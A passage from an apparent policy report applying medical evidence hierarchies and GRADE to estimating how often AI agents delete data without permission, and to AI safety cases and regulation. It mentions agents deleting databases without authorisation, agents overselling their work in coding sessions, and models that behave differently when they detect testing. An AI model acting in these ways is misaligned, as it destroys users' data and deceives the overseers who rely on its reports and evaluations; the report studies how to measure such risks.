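| 2 | Review of surveys that can be matched to local circumstances | One randomised trial, or an observational study with a dramatic effect |
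| 3 | Local sample that is not random | Follow-up of enough patients without random assignment |
| 4 | Case series | Case series, case-control studies or comparisons with past patients |
| 5 | Not applicable | Mechanism-based reasoning |

Trials can seldom answer the rare harms question, even though it sounds like the right one to ask. If 1,000 people take a drug in a trial, there is only about a 10% chance of seeing any case of a harm that affects 1 in 10,000. Trials also often exclude the people most at risk. Reeves, Herxheimer and colleagues, in *Describing rare and serious harms of interventions*, say that evidence on such harms more usually comes from medical databases, series of treated patients or striking case reports. "Rare" is also a very broad category, since the Oxford Centre's rule of thumb is that a common harm affects more than 20% of participants.

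Trials still rank first because patients fall ill for many reasons, and a comparison group is needed to show that the drug was responsible. When an AI agent deletes a database, the logs usually show that the agent did it, so the cause is fairly easy to establish. The rate is harder to establish, so the question "How common is the problem?" fits such incidents better.

Under the Oxford table, a random sample of recent sessions from the service in question would be level 1, reports from volunteers at the same company would be level 3, and METR's catalogue of 44 incidents would be level 4. Experts' estimates would have no level. This ranking is sensible as long as someone can count the events. But 10,000 randomly chosen sessions without a deletion only lower the upper bound on the rate to 3 in 10,000, and the table offers no further help in judging whether the rate is nearer 1 in 100,000 or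 1 in 10 million.

*What constitutes good evidence for public health and social policy making* (Parkhurst and Abeysinghe, 2014) argues that policymakers should ask whether evidence is appropriate to their question instead of relying on a single hierarchy. The Oxford Centre itself warns that hierarchies encourage people to stop using their judgement.

### How GRADE rates certainty

Guideline panels use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate their certainty in a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. In Parkhurst and Abeysinghe's summary, randomised trials start at high, observational studies at low and other methods at very low. Reviewers then lower the rating if they find any of five kinds of problem, each of which could affect evidence about AI agents.

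- Risk of bias: the method tends to push the answer in one direction, for example because users report only dramatic failures.
- Inconsistency: studies give different answers for no known reason. Severe overselling, for instance, appeared in 1.8% of one set of coding sessions and 0.1% of another.
- Indirectness: the evidence concerns a different system, task or set of permissions.
- Imprecision: there are too few observations to narrow down the rate.
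- Publication bias: people are less likely to publish unwelcome results.

Reviewers can also raise the rating of observational studies for any of three reasons. The first is that the effect is very large. The second is that it grows with the dose, and a comparable pattern would be agents deleting more data with each extra permission they received. The third is that the likely biases would have made the effect look smaller, so the true effect is probably at least as large as it appears. This would apply if staff reported many failures of their own company's product despite an interest in reporting few.

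The Oxford Centre says that GRADE is more accurate than simpler hierarchies but may be somewhat slower and more complicated. That seems a minor drawback for a decision about releasing an AI model, since a company might spend weeks on it.

### Expert opinion and expert evidence

Schünemann and colleagues, most of whom belong to the GRADE working group, argue that expert opinion should not be in the hierarchy because it is a conclusion, not evidence. In their view, expert evidence is what the expert has observed, which a panel can collect and appraise like other observations. In one of their examples, a surgeon who reports having operated on 100 prostate cancer patients, none of whom died of the disease, is giving evidence, but the surgeon's added claim that the operation is effective is an opinion.

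The distinction matters because other people can check how far the evidence supports the opinion. If none of 100 patients died, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3% on the death rate, but without a comparison group nobody knows how many would have survived anyway. A panel can't check an engineer's bare statement that "this agent is safe", but if she reports that she supervised 2,000 sessions, read the full logs of 300 and saw no unauthorised deletions, it can calculate its own upper bound. For failures that only the logs would reveal, the panel should probably use 300 as the sample size.

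Schünemann and colleagues collected evidence from experts for a guideline on catastrophic antiphospholipid syndrome, a rare disease that causes blood clots in several organs. They used a structured form to ask experts how many patients they had seen and how large the effects of various treatments were. They then combined the answers, appraised them as they would a case series, and rated the certainty as very low because of bias and imprecision. They still thought this was better than having each doctor rely on a handful of remembered cases.

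Their own example shows how hard it is to separate observation from judgement. An expert can report the number of patients they have seen as an observation, but estimating the size of a treatment's effect means judging what would have happened without it. Developers in METR's study got this kind of judgement wrong about AI tools. A form for people who supervise AI agents could record the counts first and put any estimates in a separate section.

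Collecting the evidence before the panel meets also makes double counting easier to spot. When five engineers each mention the same deletion in a meeting, it may sound like five deletions. The organisers can see that there was only one if each engineer has already written down the date and the system.

Most guidelines give much less detail about what their experts relied on. *What does expert opinion in guidelines mean?* examined 69 guidelines that used the term "expert opinion". They applied it to 907 of their 2,390 recommendations, but gave no rationale in 91% of those cases. Where they did cite evidence, it most often came from studies of a somewhat different question. A recommendation labelled "expert opinion" can therefore rest on anything from a guess to a reasonable extrapolation from a randomised trial.

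Experts also can't be limited to supplying observations, because somebody has to interpret the evidence. *Evidence vs Consensus in Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Djulbegovic and Guyatt, 2019) points out that evidence-based guidelines need consensus just as much as other guidelines do. The two kinds differ in whether their recommendations are consistent with the evidence.

Almost everything that an elicitation produces is opinion by Schünemann and colleagues' definition. An estimate that an agent deletes data in 1 of 100,000 sessions is a conclusion, however carefully the organisers obtained it. But an expert's scores on seed questions are observations that anyone can check. They are evidence about the expert, as a laboratory's records are evidence about a diagnostic test. The 2011 Oxford levels rank studies of a diagnostic test highest when they use blinding and compare the test's results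 with a consistent reference standard. Seed questions similarly compare an expert's answers with known ones. However, an expert who does well on seed questions about common events may still estimate very rare ones badly, just as a test validated on common conditions may not work for very rare ones.

### GRADE's questions for four kinds of testimony

The table below applies GRADE's questions to testimony about how often a specified agent deletes data without permission in ordinary use. The ratings are this report's own illustration, not the GRADE working group's. They assume that 500 users at different organisations have run a million tasks, that an independent organiser runs both panels, and that the developer asks 16 of its own staff for their opinions.

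| | Pooled user reports | Scored panel | Unscored panel | Developer's staff survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Serious: users miss or forget failures | Serious: scores test experts only on more common events | Very serious: nobody has checked the experts' accuracy | Very serious: staff may have a stake in the answer |
| Inconsistency | Serious if rates vary widely between organisations | Often serious: estimates may differ a hundredfold | Often serious: estimates may differ a hundredfold | Unclear if the developer publishes only a total |
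| Indirectness | Not serious if agent and permissions match | Serious: experts extrapolate from other evidence | Serious: experts extrapolate from other evidence | Serious if staff use other tools or permissions than customers |
| Imprecision | Not serious if users report most failures | Serious: honest ranges will be wide | Serious: ranges may be wide or falsely narrow | Very serious with 16 people |
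| Publication bias | Serious if a sponsor can withhold the results | Not serious if the organiser must publish | Not serious if the organiser must publish | Serious: the developer decides what to release |
| Certainty | Low with an audit of missed failures, otherwise very low | Very low | Very low | Very low |

The final row is the least useful. Panels start at "very low" and can't go lower, so scoring the experts doesn't change the rating, even though most readers would rightly prefer the scored panel. The other rows show what would improve each kind of testimony. The user reports, for instance, need an audit, and asking staff for counts of deletions would improve the survey more than adding another 16 people's opinions.

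The ratings also depend on the question. If the question were how often next year's agent will delete data, the user reports would become indirect evidence, because nobody has used that agent yet. The panels would be as indirect as before, so the gap between them and the user reports would be smaller.

### Fields where experts must supply a number

A medical panel with very uncertain evidence can say so and make a cautious recommendation, but a regulator that has to calculate a risk needs a number for every part of the calculation, including parts nobody has measured.

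The European Food Safety Authority, which assesses food risks for the EU, published guidance on expert elicitation in 2014. The guidance treats structured elicitation as a way to estimate quantities when data are missing or inadequate, and sets out procedures based on the Sheffield method, Cooke's classical model and Delphi. The US nuclear regulator similarly used elicitation to estimate how often large pipes break.

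Like medical reviewers, these regulators prefer good data to expert judgement, but they handle a lack of data differently. Reviewers using GRADE label the evidence, whereas a risk assessor can carry the experts' uncertainty through to the result. If experts think an agent deletes data in somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million tasks, a service that handles a million tasks a day would have between one and 100 deletions a day on average. That range is wide, but it is more useful than a "very low certainty" label for deciding how many engineers to keep on call.

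An expert's guess looks the same as a measurement once it is in a spreadsheet, so it can seem more reliable than it is. The risk assessor can avoid this by marking which inputs came from experts and showing how the result changes when those inputs vary.

### Proposals for ranking evidence about AI

Researchers have proposed several schemes for judging safety claims about AI. They grade different things, so an A in one can't be compared with a top tier in another.

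*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) comes closest to the medical ranking. A safety framework is a company's policy for keeping the risks of its most advanced models acceptable. One of the rubric's seven criteria is whether the framework would work if the company followed it. Graders judge this by asking whether there is a clear explanation of how the framework reduces risk, whether empirical evidence supports that explanation, and whether relevant experts find it credible. Alaga and colleagues consider expert agreement a weaker indicator than empirical evidence, partly because experts may be biased. They also admit that empirical evidence will often not exist yet, so graders will have to rely on expert agreement more often than the ranking suggests.

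The rubric's grades, from A to F, measure how good a framework is, not how strong the evidence is for any particular claim about a model. Alaga and colleagues suggest that experts assign the grades through surveys, Delphi studies or audits, so expert judgement determines every grade even though the rubric ranks it below empirical evidence.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and sorts the evidence in safety cases into seven categories. One category, "expert-derived" evidence, includes Delphi studies, exercises that work through possible failures, and forecasts, and is meant for use when other data are incomplete. The paper does not rank the categories, and a safety case will normally draw on several.

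For expert-derived evidence, Lee and colleagues emphasise diverse expertise, transparent reasoning and a clear account of uncertainty and consensus. These criteria are reasonable, but a panel could meet all of them and still be badly calibrated, so it would be useful to also test the panel's accuracy on questions with known answers.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) includes an earlier sketch of a safety case that gives experts a narrower role. Experts help decide which abilities would make a model too dangerous, and tests then show whether the model has them. The developer documents how it consulted the experts, who they were and what they concluded. This division makes sense because no test can determine how much ability is too much. Buhl and colleagues also acknowledge that little empirical evidence shows safety cases work, although most practitioners consider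 them effective. Practitioners' opinion would probably count as level 5 evidence under the 2009 Oxford levels.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI law, also includes expert interviews and panels in its list of ways to gather information about a serious risk, along with literature reviews, incident data and forecasts.

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes three tiers of disclosure for papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In the first tier, authors publish everything needed to repeat the evaluation. In the second, they show sensitive material to a confidential panel or independent auditors. In the third, outsiders can't examine the material even in private, and authors may mention the claim only as context,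 not as an argument that a model is safe enough to release.

These tiers rank claims by how far outsiders can check them, not by how likely they are to be true. A survey of 16 employees would qualify for the first tier if the developer published every question and answer, but it would still be weak evidence. An analysis of ten million private sessions might be excellent and still fall into the third. Vishwarupe and colleagues limit such claims because nobody outside the company can tell whether secret evidence is excellent or poor. For an expert panel, first-tier disclosure would presumably mean publishing the questions, the seed questions, each expert's anonymised estimates and the method of combining them. Little of this would be dangerous to release, so a developer would have few good reasons to keep it secret.

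### Acting before the evidence is strong

A ranking of evidence can't settle how strong the evidence must be before a government or company acts. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that governments that demand strong evidence before regulating AI will neglect risks that are hard to study. They note that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They propose that governments begin with rules that produce evidence, such as incident reporting requirements.

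Waiting alone may not produce better evidence. Vishwarupe and colleagues quote the International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by a large group of experts, as concluding that reliable testing before release has become harder. The report also found that models now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. If regulators act only on strong evidence of danger, a developer that looks less closely at its own models is less likely to face restrictions.

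The opposing worry is that weak evidence can be used to justify almost any restriction. If a vivid anecdote or a few alarmed experts were enough, governments could block useful products over risks that turn out to be negligible, and the people who would have benefited might never know. Medicine adopted evidence hierarchies partly because confident experts had recommended treatments that did harm. Safety rules can also do harm. For example, requiring users to approve every command may teach them to click "yes" without reading.

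Much of this dispute becomes easier once the cost of a particular measure is on the table. Suppose that an unauthorised deletion costs $10,000 on average, and that a panel's estimates of the rate range from 1 in 5,000 tasks to 1 in 500,000. A confirmation step that prevents 90% of deletions and costs one cent per task pays for itself if the rate is above

0.01/(0.9 × 10,000) ≈ 1 in 900,000.

Every expert on the panel puts the rate higher than that, so the confirmation step is worthwhile whichever of them is right. Suppose a human review has the same effect but costs $1 per task. It pays for itself only if the rate is above 1 in 9,000, and only the most worried experts think it is. The panel's estimates are weak evidence, but they are enough to justify the confirmation step. They are not enough to decide on human review, so it would be worth paying for an audit of the logs before making that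 decision.

The effect of very uncertain evidence also depends on who has the burden of proof. Buhl and colleagues describe a safety case as assuming that a system is unsafe until the developer argues convincingly that it is safe. Under that rule, a developer can't release a model if the evidence is very uncertain, but it can if a regulator must instead prove that the model is dangerous.
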